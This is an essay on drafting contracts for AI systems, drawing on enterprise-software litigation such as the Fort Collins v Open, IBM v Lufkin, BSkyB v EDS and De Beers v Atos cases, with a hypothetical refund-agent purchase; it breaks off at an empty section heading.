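# Contracting for AI behavior: lessons from failed enterprise software litigation

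## How large software contracts work and what court cases can show

Companies buy their largest software systems under contracts that fix what the supplier will deliver, how the buyer will check it and who bears the loss if the project fails. Many of the projects that ended in court were attempts to install an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, a single system that runs a company's core work, such as orders, stock, payroll and accounts. English and American judges have spent decades working out what the parties to such projects promised each other. Companies now sign contracts for AI systems too, and the older disputes are the obvious place to look for guidance, although AI systems differ from ERP systems in ways that matter when drafting a contract.

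### The parties and the stages

An ERP project usually has three parties. A software maker, such as the German company SAP, licenses a standard product. The buyer hires another firm, called an integrator, to install the product and adapt it to the business. The buyer also has to supply data, staff time and decisions about how the business should run. At the American utility National Grid, one new system was meant to replace many older programs for human resources, finance, billing, accounting, payroll and operations support, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Lawsuits Show It Takes Two Parties to Spark IT Project Dumpster Fire*.

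The buyer starts with a tender, inviting bids against a list of requirements, and suppliers answer with proposals and demonstrations. The buyer and the winning bidder then agree the specification, the contract's written description of what the system must do. During the build, the integrator configures the product, writes extra code where the standard version does not fit, connects it to the buyer's other systems and copies the old data across. The integrator tests the result, and then the buyer's staff try it on their everyday tasks. At go-live, the business starts to depend on the new system. National Grid reported that after its go-live, closing the monthly books took 43 working days instead of the usual four.

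Support comes last and can cost more than all the earlier stages combined. When the insurance arm of the British Co-op hired IBM in 2015, the price was £50.2 million to deliver the system and £125.6 million to manage it for ten years, according to *Complex, messy and interesting*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters on the lawsuit that followed. The stages also overlap in real projects. Some projects, including the Co-op's, replace the sequence with short cycles of building and testing, a method called Agile.

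In a hypothetical AI purchase, a retailer buys an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can take actions as well as write text, to handle 50,000 refund conversations a month. The agent reads the customer's messages, looks up the order, applies the refund policy, and then pays the refund, refuses it, or passes the customer to a person. The parties are much the same as in an ERP project. One company develops the underlying model, another writes the agent's instructions and connects it to the order and payment systems, and the retailer has to explain its refund policy, including the unwritten parts.

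### The terms that decide a dispute

The specification matters most when the parties are in dispute, because it is the standard for judging everything else. An acceptance test is an agreed test that decides whether the buyer must accept and pay for the system. ERP contracts often grade defects by severity to determine whether the system passes. According to Linklaters, under the Co-op contract a single defect in either of the two most severe classes was enough to fail the test in which the buyer's users tried the system.

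A warranty is a promise about the quality or performance of what the supplier provides. The retailer's contract might include a warranty that the agent will follow the written refund policy. If the agent does not, the retailer can usually claim compensation, but it may not be able to end the contract. That requires a material breach, meaning one serious enough to let the other side end the contract (the nearest term in English law is repudiatory breach). Ending a contract is risky, because a party that does so without good grounds commits a repudiatory breach of its own. The English High Court found in 2021 that IBM had done this when it ended its contract with the Co-op's insurer.

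A liability cap is the most that a party can be made to pay under the contract. Suppose the agent's supplier has capped its liability at $400,000, and the agent wrongly pays out $40 in 2% of its 50,000 conversations a month. Those 1,000 wrong payments total $40,000 a month, so the supplier reaches its cap after ten months and the retailer bears any further losses.

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test questions or tasks that an AI system gets right. Developers publish these scores because they make models easy to compare.

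Behavioral reliability is how consistently a system does what it should across repeated runs, reworded requests and real conditions, and how bad its failures are. Two refund agents could both score 95% on the same test, but a retailer would much prefer one that fails by asking for an order number it already has to one that fails by refunding a thief.

### How often projects go wrong

People in the software trade often quote alarming failure rates, many of which conflate lateness, cost and disappointment. Of the three, cost has good data. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that firms and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. It reports the ratio of actual to estimated cost for 4,677 of them, where 1.0 means on budget. The median ratio was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8.

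The gap between those two numbers is the main finding. *Author's clarification*, a follow-up note by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023), reports that 1,870 projects, or 40%, ran over budget, and 495, a little over a tenth of all projects, cost more than double the estimate. (The original article's figure of 26.5% for this second group is a share of the overrunning projects, not of all projects.) Most projects came in near or below the estimate, but a minority overran by so much that they raised the average to 1.8.

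The overruns fit a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. Among projects that cost more than twice the estimate, the fitted formula for the share that cost more than x times the estimate is (x/2) to the power of −1.3. For x = 10 that is about 12%, or roughly one in eighty of all the projects. The observed share above ten times the estimate is somewhat higher than the fitted one.

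The 1,612 ERP projects in the sample had a median ratio of actual to estimated cost of 0.9 and a mean of 1.3, although the worst cost almost 80 times its estimate. These averages look better than the reputation of ERP projects suggests, but they offer little reassurance. The shape of the overrun distribution did not differ significantly between project types, and with tails this heavy, the mean depends on whether the sample happens to include a few disasters.

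*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025), a later and bleaker study by largely the same team, compared 23 types of project and found that IT had the fattest tail. Percival, who summarizes the paper in a newsletter on government reform, reports that 41% of 5,360 IT projects ran over budget and 18% did so by more than half, and that this last group overran by 453% on average. The tail exponent was 1.3 in the earlier study and is 0.92 in this one. Below 1, the theoretical average no longer exists, because the worst overrun tends to grow so much with the size of the sample that the mean never settles. The change in the exponent between two studies of similar size also shows how hard it is to estimate the tail.

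There is little sign of improvement. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) examined 1,471 projects and found that one in six overran by 200% on average. The 2022 study detected no significant change in overruns across the 13 years it covered. *How IT Managers Fail Software Projects* (Nielsen, 2025) quotes the engineer Robert Charette as saying that global IT spending has more than tripled since 2005 after inflation, while success rates have not markedly improved.

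These figures probably make the industry look better than it is. The 2022 team asked 367 firms for data and 29 agreed, and firms that track their projects closely are likely to run them better. The sample also leaves out projects that the buyer cancelled. More important for a contract, the ratio measures only cost, so a project that came in on budget but produced a system nobody could use counts as a success.

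### How few disputes reach a judge

The Technology and Construction Court in London, which specializes in IT disputes, received 450 new claims in the year to September 2025, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Annual Report of the Technology and Construction Court 2024–2025* (2026). Of the 102 trials in the court's diary, 15 went ahead and were contested, and the parties settled the other 87 (85%). These figures include building and procurement cases, so they are of little use for judging software cases alone, but the judges saw a growing number of disputes over complex software and IT systems.

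Trials are rarer still in the American federal courts. In the same twelve months, 0.4% of civil cases reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. The share was 4.3% in 1990, as U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* shows. A large number of personal-injury claims lowers the recent figure. The category closest to software disputes, general contract suits between citizens of different states, had 193 trials in 11,348 cases, or 1.7%. The other cases did not all settle, because American judges dismiss or decide many suits on written motions. Much of what is known about how they read software contracts comes from those rulings.

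Many technology disputes never reach a public court. *Evolving dispute resolution* (2024), a survey by the law firm CMS, found that 59% of respondents had used mediation for a technology dispute in the previous three years and 56% had used arbitration, in which the parties appoint a private judge. The firm adds that many disputes settle before proceedings begin. *The Resolution of Technology Disputes* (Gluyas, Sanderson and Woods, 2025), which reports on a meeting of practitioners, says that the contract usually determines how a dispute is resolved and that confidentiality is one attraction of arbitration. The American Arbitration Association's *Technology Dispute Resolution 2024* (2025) counts 619 technology cases filed in 2024, with claims of $1.2 billion, and reports that 44% of cases settled before an award.

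Both sides have an incentive to settle, because working out who caused a failure is slow and expensive, and both have usually contributed to it. The Co-op and IBM took almost three years to get to court, spent two months there, and then waited about a year for the judgment. Most litigants stop earlier. National Grid's suit against its integrator, Wipro, ended in a $75 million settlement, and Bridgestone and IBM dropped theirs and paid their own lawyers. No court decided whether the allegations in either case were true.

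### What a judgment is evidence of

Legal scholars have studied this filtering for forty years. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that disputes that go to judgment are "neither a random nor a representative sample" of all disputes. Klerman and Lee quote this phrase in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* as the article's lasting contribution. When both sides expect the same result, they can settle on those terms and save the cost of a trial. The remaining cases tend to be those where the outcome was hard to predict or one party badly misjudged it. Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would, under certain conditions, win about half of all trials. This prediction has held up less well, and Klerman and Lee note that most other models of litigation do not support it.

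Court judgments cannot show how often a given mistake in a software project leads to failure, or how often suppliers are to blame. Suppose that eight out of ten judgments described a buyer who went live before testing was complete. That would not establish that going live early causes projects to fail, because the companies that did so successfully never sued, and nobody has counted them.

Court cases are good evidence of how courts read contract clauses. If a court rules that a supplier loses its excuse by not sending a required notice, that ruling binds or guides later courts, however unusual the dispute was. Judgments are also unusually good case histories, because the parties had to hand over internal documents and their witnesses faced cross-examination. The Co-op judgment runs to 175 pages. One such history can prove that a particular chain of events is possible, which is often what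 someone drafting a contract needs to know.

The skepticism can go too far. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, argue that selection is only partial, so the share of trials plaintiffs win can still support some valid inferences about the law. But their argument concerns win rates across many cases, and there are too few judgments on failed ERP projects to draw inferences that way.

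### Where AI systems differ

The refund agent has three properties with no close match in an ERP system. The most obvious is that its outputs vary. A language model typically builds a reply by choosing one piece of text after another according to probabilities, so the agent can grant a refund for a complaint one day and refuse it for the same complaint the next. A small change of wording can also change the decision. An ERP system should calculate the same total for an invoice every time, and when it doesn't, an engineer can usually reproduce the fault and fix it.

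Nobody can write a complete list of what the refund agent does, because customers can write anything to it, for example that a neighbor took the parcel or that a shop assistant promised an exception. An ERP specification can run to a thousand pages of requirements, such as a second approval for orders above a certain value. ERP specifications have gaps too, but somebody could have added each missing item.

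The supplier can also change the system after delivery. It may choose to replace the underlying model with a newer one, or it may have to because the model's developer has withdrawn the old version. ERP makers issue updates too, but they list the changes in release notes. Nobody can list every refund request that a new model will treat differently, so the retailer may end up with a different system from the one it accepted.

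A skeptic can fairly say that these properties make the old cases a poor guide. The ERP disputes concerned a fixed product that could be checked against a list and had countable defects. An agent that handles 50,000 conversations a month and makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 will make about five a month indefinitely, with no faulty line of code causing them. It would fail a test that allows no serious defects, even if the staff it replaces made fifty such mistakes a month.

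The ERP cases usually depended on what the parties had promised and what they could prove, rather than on the software itself. The Co-op's dispute with IBM depended largely on whether the buyer had validly disputed an invoice, and on notices that IBM never sent. The court could have reasoned the same way if the product had been an AI refund agent. Practitioners seem to agree. The American law firm Loeb, reporting on a roundtable in February 2026, applied its experience of failed implementations directly to business software with AI built in. It advised buyers to have the supplier demonstrate the system on the buyer's own processes and data before signing, and to test thoroughly before go-live.

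Loeb's report deserves some caution. It says that most implementation failures stem from inadequate testing, but a litigator's caseload cannot support a claim about most failures. The report also concerns AI features inside conventional business software, a milder case than an agent that talks to customers and pays them.

Still, the reply holds for most of a contract, because rules about notices, invoices, caps and termination do not depend on what the software does. The reply is weakest on proof. A buyer with a faulty ERP system can show a judge the defect, but the retailer with five wrong refunds has to show that five is over the limit the supplier promised, which it can do only if the contract gave a number and a way of measuring it.

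## Checking the supplier's claims before signing

A buyer usually gets the first performance figures from the supplier's sales team, months before the lawyers draft anything. A buyer who signs because of a false statement may be able to sue for misrepresentation. This is separate from a claim for breach of contract and can be worth far more, because the contract's limits on liability often do not apply to it. One sentence in the contract can affect whether the buyer still has this claim when the project fails.

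### A bidder that graded itself

In February 2018 the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, invited bids for a billing system to serve its utilities and a new municipal broadband service. The tender listed about 2,000 functions, and each bidder had to grade its software on every one, from A to G. An A meant the function was already in the base software and needed configuration but no modification, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado in *City of Fort Collins v. Open International, LLC* (2023). Open International (Open), a Florida company, gave itself an A on 89.7% of the functions. The city chose Open and signed in August.

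The broadband service went live a year later, two months behind schedule and without some critical functions. The other utilities never went live. The parties signed 29 change requests and agreed to share $3.07 million of extra cost, with the city paying 55%. In April 2021 an outside consultant still advised the city to carry on. When the two sides reviewed the list of functions together that spring, the city had accepted only 17.3% of those in scope. The city's finance chief testified that this was when it looked as if "we may have gotten swindled". The city sued in July, having paid Open about $8.8 million.

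In March 2018, before answering the tender, Open assessed its own software and classed 59.4% of the functions as current. On a list of 2,000, that is about 600 fewer than it claimed to the city. This assessment, the most damaging document in the case, came out only after the suit began, when Open had to hand over its files.

*City of Fort Collins v. Open International, LLC* (2025), the Tenth Circuit's ruling on Open's appeal, describes Open's explanation. Open's president testified that the code also existed for another group of functions, labeled as planned for 2018, but that Open had not yet built them into the new version. On that reading, an A was correct for both groups. The city presented evidence that bidders are expected to grade a product as it stands on the day they respond. The president's trial testimony also differed from an earlier deposition, and a juror asked the judge what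 to do about that.

The explanation isn't absurd, and the appeal judges did not say which reading of an A was right. They held that the jury had heard enough evidence to choose. The 17.3% is the share the city had accepted three years into the project, so it can't be compared directly with the 89.7%, which measures something different.

In its bid, Open also graded a customer portal that it had written itself, although there was evidence that it already planned to use another company's. The city learned of the switch before signing, but Open's president agreed at trial that nobody had told the city the replacement had not been graded.

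In late 2023 the jury found that Open had fraudulently induced the city to sign. It also found negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement), but decided that the city had given up that claim by continuing with the project. Open argued that the city had given up the fraud claim too, because the city knew by spring 2020 that the software had serious gaps. The Tenth Circuit disagreed, since a buyer can know that software is bad without knowing that the seller lied about it.

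The city could then either keep the contract and claim damages, or undo it (rescission) and recover what it had spent. It chose rescission, which also ended Open's own claim for breach of contract. The award was $13.5 million, or $19.9 million with interest, according to the City of Fort Collins (2024). The appeal judges upheld it in July 2025.

A customer that wins a judgment may still have trouble collecting it. Law360's running record of the case, *City of Fort Collins v. Open International, LLC et al* (2021), notes that the city accused Open in November 2024 of shifting assets to avoid paying. *Florida Co. Blames Holland & Hart For $21M Judgment* (Dupont, 2026) reports that a defendant company has since sued one of its former lawyers for negligence over the judgment, which had grown to more than $21 million.

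### Why the merger clause did not protect Open

Open had good reason to want the dispute treated as a breach of contract, because the contract capped damages at the previous twelve months' fees and only required Open to redo the work if it broke a warranty. Open relied partly on the merger clause, also called an integration or entire agreement clause, which makes the written document the whole agreement. Such a clause normally stops either side from enforcing a promise that isn't in the document.

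Under Colorado law a general merger clause does not block a misrepresentation claim. The duty not to trick someone into signing comes from the general law and exists before any contract does, so a clause has to rule out such claims specifically. Open's clause did not mention misrepresentation or reliance. The parties had also written in the contract's introduction that the city had proceeded "with reasonable reliance on Open's representations".

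Open also relied on the economic loss rule, which prevents a party that has lost only money from presenting a breach of contract as a tort, a civil wrong that exists independently of any contract. Open argued that because its grades were part of the contract, any error in them was only a breach. The Tenth Circuit rejected this argument because lying to obtain a contract is a separate wrong from failing to perform it. It followed a 2016 Colorado ruling about a web developer who allegedly took on work it knew it could not do.

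Utah's highest court has called that distinction "illusory" where the parties later write the subject of the false statement into the contract. In a 2018 case, it held that a fraud claim cannot proceed if it completely overlaps with a contract claim. A Utah buyer who attaches the supplier's answers to the contract may therefore lose an uncapped fraud claim and be left with a capped contract claim. The ruling did not apply to the Fort Collins contract, which was under Colorado law.

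The Colorado Supreme Court has since confirmed that state's position, holding that the economic loss rule does not bar a claim for fraud that induced the other party to sign the contract, according to Colorado Lawyer's *Veolia Water Technologies, Inc. v. Antero Treatment LLC* (2026). Clark Hill's *Colorado Supreme Court Holds the Economic Loss Rule Does Not Bar Fraudulent* (2026) describes facts that resemble a software sale with a performance figure. Veolia was to build a wastewater plant that had to stay within a daily limit on electricity. Four days before signing, it discovered that the plant would probably exceed the limit and did not disclose this. The resulting judgment was $215.2 million, despite the merger clause.

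### The sentence that saved IBM

Lufkin Industries, a Texas machinery maker, was shopping for an ERP system in 2009. IBM told it that a preconfigured package would meet 80% of its requirements without any custom work, and that installation would take four to six months. IBM knew that neither claim was true. This account comes from the Texas Supreme Court's 2019 opinion in *International Business Machines Corporation v. Lufkin Industries, LLC*, which takes the facts in the light most favorable to Lufkin because the jury had sided with it. Lufkin switched off its old system on January 1, 2012, and could not invoice customers or calculate payroll with the new one. Lufkin had paid IBM almost $13 million, about double the original price, and it paid other consultants $7.5 million to fix the system.

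The jury awarded Lufkin $21 million for fraudulent inducement by IBM. The Texas Supreme Court threw out the entire award, although IBM no longer disputed that it had knowingly misrepresented the system. Fraud requires the victim to have relied on the false statement, and Lufkin had signed a contract stating, in two places, that it was not relying on any representation not specified in the contract.

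Texas law agrees with Colorado law that a merger clause is not enough on its own. Unlike Open, IBM had a non-reliance clause, in which the buyer declares that it did not rely on what the seller said. To decide whether to enforce such a clause, Texas courts consider whether the parties negotiated the terms and discussed the disputed issue, whether the buyer had a lawyer, whether the parties dealt at arm's length and knew business, and whether the wording was clear. Lufkin argued that the clauses were boilerplate, but the court noted that Lufkin had negotiated other parts of the contract and did not claim it had been unable to negotiate these.

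Lufkin's best argument was that the contract did include the 80% claim. Under a heading for custom enhancements, the parties had written "None", and Lufkin read this as confirmation that the package would work as sold. The judges thought it showed, at most, that the parties had not yet agreed on any enhancements. The clause covered only representations "not specified" in the contract, so an explicit promise there to meet 80% of a list of requirements without custom code would probably have fallen outside it.

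Lufkin also claimed that IBM had kept lying after the contract began, to win approval for delays and price increases. That claim failed too, because Lufkin had signed nine change requests, and in each one it accepted the original contract terms again, including the statement that it was not relying on IBM. Lufkin did get a new trial on its claim for breach of contract.

A clause that contradicts the sales talk can have the same effect. Foley & Lardner's *Liar, Liar* describes another 2019 Texas case, in which a car dealer said that Mercedes-Benz had led it to expect a move to McAllen. The signed agreement covered only a dealership in Harlingen. The jury's award included $115 million in punitive damages, but the dealer ended up with nothing.

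### What Sky could and could not prove

English judges are less willing to let contract wording protect a party that lied. In Pearson v Dublin Corporation (1907), the House of Lords decided that a clause requiring a contractor to check the facts for itself did not protect the other side from liability for fraud. The High Court in London was similarly strict in a 2010 software case, BSkyB v EDS.

The broadcaster Sky hired EDS in 2000 to build a customer service system and have it running in nine months, on a budget of £47.6 million. By Sky's account the system was finished in March 2006 and cost about £265 million. Sky alleged five kinds of false statement, concerning staff, time, cost, proven technology and working methods. It won on only one, as two barristers explain in *BSkyB v EDS* (2010), published by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers.

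EDS had stated that it had properly analyzed how long the work would take, but the judge found that it had not worked out what had to be done, in what order or by how many people, and that the executive leading the bid had simply offered the date that Sky wanted. The In-House Lawyer adds that EDS made the claim both in its bid and in correspondence from that executive, and that Sky relied on it in choosing EDS. Unlike EDS, Open had an assessment, but kept it from the buyer.

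Vague claims are easy to make honestly and hard to disprove later, and Sky's case on staffing failed because EDS had worded its claim so loosely. EDS had written that it had the resources for the project. Sky took this to mean that EDS had set particular people aside. The judge took it to mean that a large group of companies could find suitable people when the project needed them, and EDS had reasonable grounds for saying that.

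The contract's £30 million liability cap covered Sky's claim for breach of contract but not the fraud. EDS, by then owned by Hewlett-Packard, settled for £318 million, almost seven times the original budget, according to Satellite Today's *BSkyB Wins $460.3 Million Settlement with HP-Owned Systems Integrator* (2010). The entire agreement clause did not protect EDS either. Building Law Monthly's *The Scope of an Entire Agreement Clause* stresses that this part of the ruling depended on the clause's wording, so a different wording could still exclude liability for a merely negligent misstatement.

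### Accuracy figures for AI systems

Open's grades referred to functions that someone could look for, but an AI supplier's claim is usually a percentage, which can be true of one set of inputs and badly wrong for another.

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case against Workado, a company that advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that the tool's model had been trained for academic writing and that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text. Guessing would score 50% if half of the test texts came from AI. Workado settled, and the resulting order bars it from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The order protects future customers but does not repay businesses that bought the tool because of the 98% claim.

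Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' records for hospital staff, advertised a severe hallucination (made-up statement) rate of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed in a 2024 settlement that, if it advertises such figures, it will either disclose what they mean and how it calculates them or hire an independent auditor.

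To support that claim with 95% confidence, a reviewer would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. With only 100,000 summaries, the reviewer would find none about 37% of the time by chance, even if the true rate were exactly one in 100,000. For the retailer's refund agent, 300,000 summaries is six months of conversations, all read by people who can recognize a severe error. A supplier that quotes such a rate should be able to say who reviewed the summaries.

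Tyndaris, an investment firm, managed money for VWM, a Hong Kong businessman's company, using an AI system that traded on signals from news and social media. VWM stopped the trading after heavy losses in early 2018. Tyndaris sued in London for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what the system could do. The dispute was partly about back-tests, which simulate how a system would have traded on past data. The case appears to have settled, and no judge ruled on whether the back-tests had misled anyone.

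### What to ask for with a figure

Suppose the supplier advertises that its refund agent handles 95% of refund requests correctly. While several bidders are still competing for the work, the retailer should ask in writing how the supplier got that number. The answers below are invented, but they show the level of detail the retailer should insist on.

| Ask for | A usable answer |
|---|---|
| Test set | 1,200 refund conversations from three clothing retailers in 2026, 60 of them attempted frauds; the buyer may read them |
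| System version | Release 4.2 of the agent, running on a named and dated version of the underlying model |
| Settings | The same instructions, order lookup and refund limits that the buyer will receive |
| Number of runs | Each conversation five times, with every result counted |
| Who graded | Two refund supervisors working separately, who disagreed on 4% of cases |
| Internal results | Every test of this release and the one before it, including those that the supplier did not advertise |

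Fort Collins would have benefited most from asking Open about its internal results and the version of the portal it would deliver. If the city had asked directly whether it would get the portal that was graded, Open would have had to admit the switch or tell a plain lie, which is much easier to prove than silence. A buyer should also ask to see the work behind any promised delivery date. EDS, for example, would have had no proper analysis to show.

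Some suppliers will say that their test set is confidential, or that publishing it would let competitors train on it. Both are reasonable concerns, but the buyer can read the test set under a confidentiality agreement. The integrator may also have only the scores that the model's developer published. That is useful to know, because it means nobody has tested the agent on refunds and the buyer should not pay as though somebody had. Even an honest score from a careful test can mislead because of what such tests measure.

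### Rerunning a sample

The retailer can check the supplier's 95% figure itself in a couple of weeks. It draws 200 past refund conversations at random from its own records, removes personal details, and has two experienced employees decide the correct outcome of each before they see what the agent does. It does not show the supplier the sample. The supplier then provides the release it plans to deliver, connected to a test copy of the order system, and the retailer runs the conversations itself, because a demonstration on cases the supplier picked shows little.

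An agent that handles 95% of such cases correctly would fail about ten of the 200, and it would fail twenty or more in only about three of every thousand such tests. Twenty failures would therefore be strong evidence that the 95% does not hold for this retailer's customers, though not that the supplier lied, because the supplier may have tested on easier conversations. Fifteen failures would be ambiguous, and the retailer should run more cases. Two hundred cases are far too few to estimate how often the agent makes rare and costly mistakes, such as paying a thief.

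A buyer that discovers before signing that a claim is false, and signs anyway, will struggle to argue later that it relied on the claim. Checking is still worthwhile, because a lower price or a different supplier is better than a strong lawsuit. But the retailer that measures 88% should put that figure in the contract, or make the supplier improve the agent before signing, rather than leave the brochure's 95% in place and hope to sue over it.

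### Writing the answers into the contract

In Illinois Lawyer Now, a consultant on ERP contracts advises attaching the supplier's proposals and marketing material to the contract. This is better than what Lufkin did, but it brings in vague claims along with precise ones, and EDS's statement about resources shows that a vague claim is worth little in court. A short schedule of the claims that mattered to the decision is safer.

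Each entry should state something that has already happened. Open argued that its grades were predictions of what the software would do by go-live, because in Colorado a failed prediction is not fraud. An entry for the refund agent might read, "On March 1, 2027, release 4.2, with the settings in Schedule 2, reached the correct decision in 1,140 of the 1,200 conversations in Schedule 3." That statement is either true or false on the day the parties sign. The contract needs a separate warranty for how the agent will perform afterward. The drafter should also delete any wording that makes the claims a matter of opinion. The Fort Collins contract described the grading criteria as "open to interpretation", and Open relied on that phrase on appeal, but raised it too late for the judges to consider.

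Suppliers have a fair reason for wanting a non-reliance clause, since their staff may talk to a buyer for months and any optimistic remark could become grounds for a lawsuit. The retailer can accept the clause if it exempts the schedule and the contract also states that the retailer relied on the schedule when it decided to sign. If a supplier advertises 95% on its website but refuses to put the figure in the schedule, the buyer has reason to doubt it.

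Change requests need the same exemption, because Lufkin lost its later fraud claim through paperwork it signed to keep the project moving. The risk is greater for an AI agent because the supplier may replace the model several times a year. Each replacement that needs the buyer's approval should come with new test results, added to the schedule with a new date.

Two more clauses protect the value of the claim. One keeps fraud outside the liability cap, as Veolia's contract did. The other preserves the buyer's right to sue for misrepresentation even though the same statements are now contract terms. Judges who take Utah's view may not honor the second clause, so the buyer's lawyer should check how the proposed governing law treats fraud claims before agreeing to it. Suppliers' standard terms usually apply the law of a state the supplier chose, and buyers often leave that term unchanged.

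## Writing down what the system must do

Besides the schedule of sales claims, the contract needs a specification of what the supplier still has to deliver. Buyers and suppliers often sign before either side knows in detail what the system must do, and agree to work out the details during the project. The English case De Beers v Atos Origin is about who pays when the work turns out to be much larger than anyone expected.

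### A fixed price for half-known requirements

De Beers, the diamond company, was moving part of its business to Botswana and wanted one system to track rough diamonds from sorting to sale. The work is unusual, with more than 16,000 categories of uncut stone. The consultancy Accenture had already tried to rebuild the company's stock systems, but the project ended after three years without achieving most of its aims.

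In the summer of 2007 De Beers chose the IT firm Atos, which had bid just under £3 million. Atos was to spend nearly eight weeks finding out what De Beers needed before the two sides settled the final price. According to the High Court's judgment in *De Beers UK Ltd v Atos Origin IT Services UK Ltd* (2010), this analysis phase went badly. De Beers's staff came to workshops without having agreed among themselves what they wanted, and Atos had allowed too little time and too few resources. Atos's lead analyst thought the phase was about half as long as it should have been and warned his project manager, who replied that they would just have to make assumptions.

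Atos signed a fixed-price contract in November anyway, with delivery due at the end of June 2008. When its analysts studied the processes properly that winter, the 65 requirements grew to 128, or 106 without a new stage that De Beers agreed to pay for. Atos had planned for two business analysts and needed ten. In the spring De Beers reluctantly accepted later delivery dates but withheld payment of an invoice for about £324,000. The judge found that it had no right to do this and did it only to put pressure on Atos.

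In June Atos told De Beers that finishing the work would cost £4.6 million on top of the original £2.9 million. Atos would continue only if De Beers paid for time spent instead of a fixed price and dropped any claims about the work so far. De Beers had not agreed by the deadline, so Atos's staff stopped work and handed in their passes. De Beers ended the contract three days later.

The contract allowed Atos to stop work until De Beers paid an overdue invoice, and the judge thought that De Beers would have paid at once if Atos had threatened only that. But Atos refused to finish the project unless De Beers agreed to new terms, and the judge held that this was a repudiatory breach. *Unravelling the Loose Threads of a Failed Project* (SCL, 2011), written by De Beers's lawyers, advises suppliers to make sure the contract gives them the right to stop work before they do so to improve their bargaining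 position.

### Changes and details

Atos also argued that the project had grown and that De Beers should pay for the extra work. This argument is common in software disputes. The supplier calls a new demand a change, which costs extra, and the buyer calls it a detail of what the supplier already promised.

The experts for both sides agreed that a change in breadth adds a function that was clearly outside the project, while a change in depth makes a planned function bigger or more complicated. De Beers accepted that it had to pay for breadth, so the dispute was over depth. Its lawyers argued that the requirements documents were meant to evolve and that only the final versions counted. The judge instead measured changes against the versions that existed at signing, as Atos wanted (Parris, 2011, *De Beers v Atos Origin*). This helped Atos less than it might have, because the contract provided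 for those versions to be "enhanced or clarified" later.

Atos's expert, Martyn Thomas, proposed a test for telling a change from a detail. Extra complexity would be a change if a reasonable system could have met the requirement as first written at a much lower cost than the system the buyer turned out to need. The judge thought this might work for a familiar business process, such as billing at a law firm. But De Beers's operations were unique, so no supplier could have known what a reasonable minimum looked like. The judge asked instead whether the new process fell within an activity that the original documents described. The description of one step in preparing diamonds for mixing had grown from four lines to almost four pages, and he ruled that the expanded process was only a detail. Splitting the mixed diamonds into boxes for customers appeared nowhere in the original documents, so it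 was a change, for which De Beers had agreed to pay £415,000.

Atos did better where it had written down an assumption. The contract stated that the system would need only minor adaptation for each country, but the countries worked quite differently. Botswana, for example, moved its stones in pots and tins instead of trunks and packets. The judge valued Atos's claim for these differences at between £125,000 and £150,000. Thomas had also classed many other requirements as changes because they had become more complex, but the judge accepted only one group of these, worth about £17,500.

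Refunds are much closer to law-firm billing than to diamond sorting, so a supplier might persuade a judge to use Thomas's test for the retailer's refund agent. Both sides should want to avoid having a court decide this. If the specification only requires the agent to "handle refund requests", the parties can argue for months about whether that includes goods the customer bought through another company's marketplace. A short list of exclusions and assumptions in the specification would settle that question.

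### What "robust" turned out to mean

Words that describe quality cause a different problem. Self-employed subpostmasters run many British Post Office branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls shown by its accounting software, Horizon. A group of 555 subpostmasters sued, saying that faults in the software had produced false shortfalls. According to a *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, the court had to decide, among other things, whether Horizon was "robust" and whether its bugs could cause discrepancies in branch accounts.

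In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), the High Court found that Horizon was "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010, "slightly more robust" after that, and "more robust" from 2017, according to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020). A *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), prepared for the Post Office, described the finding that the latest version was "relatively robust" as the only good news.

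So robustness was a matter of degree, and it took two experts and a long trial to establish how robust the system was. A buyer who asks for a "robust" or "accurate" refund agent leaves a judge to decide, years later, how many mistakes are too many.

### Why every specification has gaps

Economists and legal scholars have argued for decades that nobody can write a complete contract, one that settles what each side must do in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons and applies them to AI. Drafters can't think of every situation, and writing down the ones they do think of takes time and money. Some things that matter are too hard to describe clearly or to prove to a judge. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas at $200 leaves out what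 happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

De Beers and Atos left a gap on purpose, but they did not agree clearly who would pay to fill it. English judges settle such questions by reading the contract as a reasonable business would have read it at the time, given what both sides knew. Both sides knew that the analysis phase had fallen short, so the judge concluded that Atos had signed "with its eyes at least half open" and had taken the risk.

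Judges also add terms that are too obvious to write down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who earns a fixed amount for each box she carries across a room. When a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract does not mention vases, because she knows that she would lose money or damage her reputation by breaking it. A robot that earns points only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems, like contracts, will always need to draw on rules that their designers did not write.

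Today's language models have learned many such rules from their training text, and one would probably avoid the vase. The buyer's problem is that the model fills the gap itself, mid-conversation, and a judge may later fill it differently. Suppose a customer returns a suit a day late because of a funeral, and the refund policy has no exception for bereavement. The agent will answer, but perhaps not the same way each time.

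A court can supply an obvious rule that a contract leaves out, such as not showing a customer somebody else's order, but it is very unlikely to supply a number, such as a limit on wrong refunds.

### The five parts of a behavior contract

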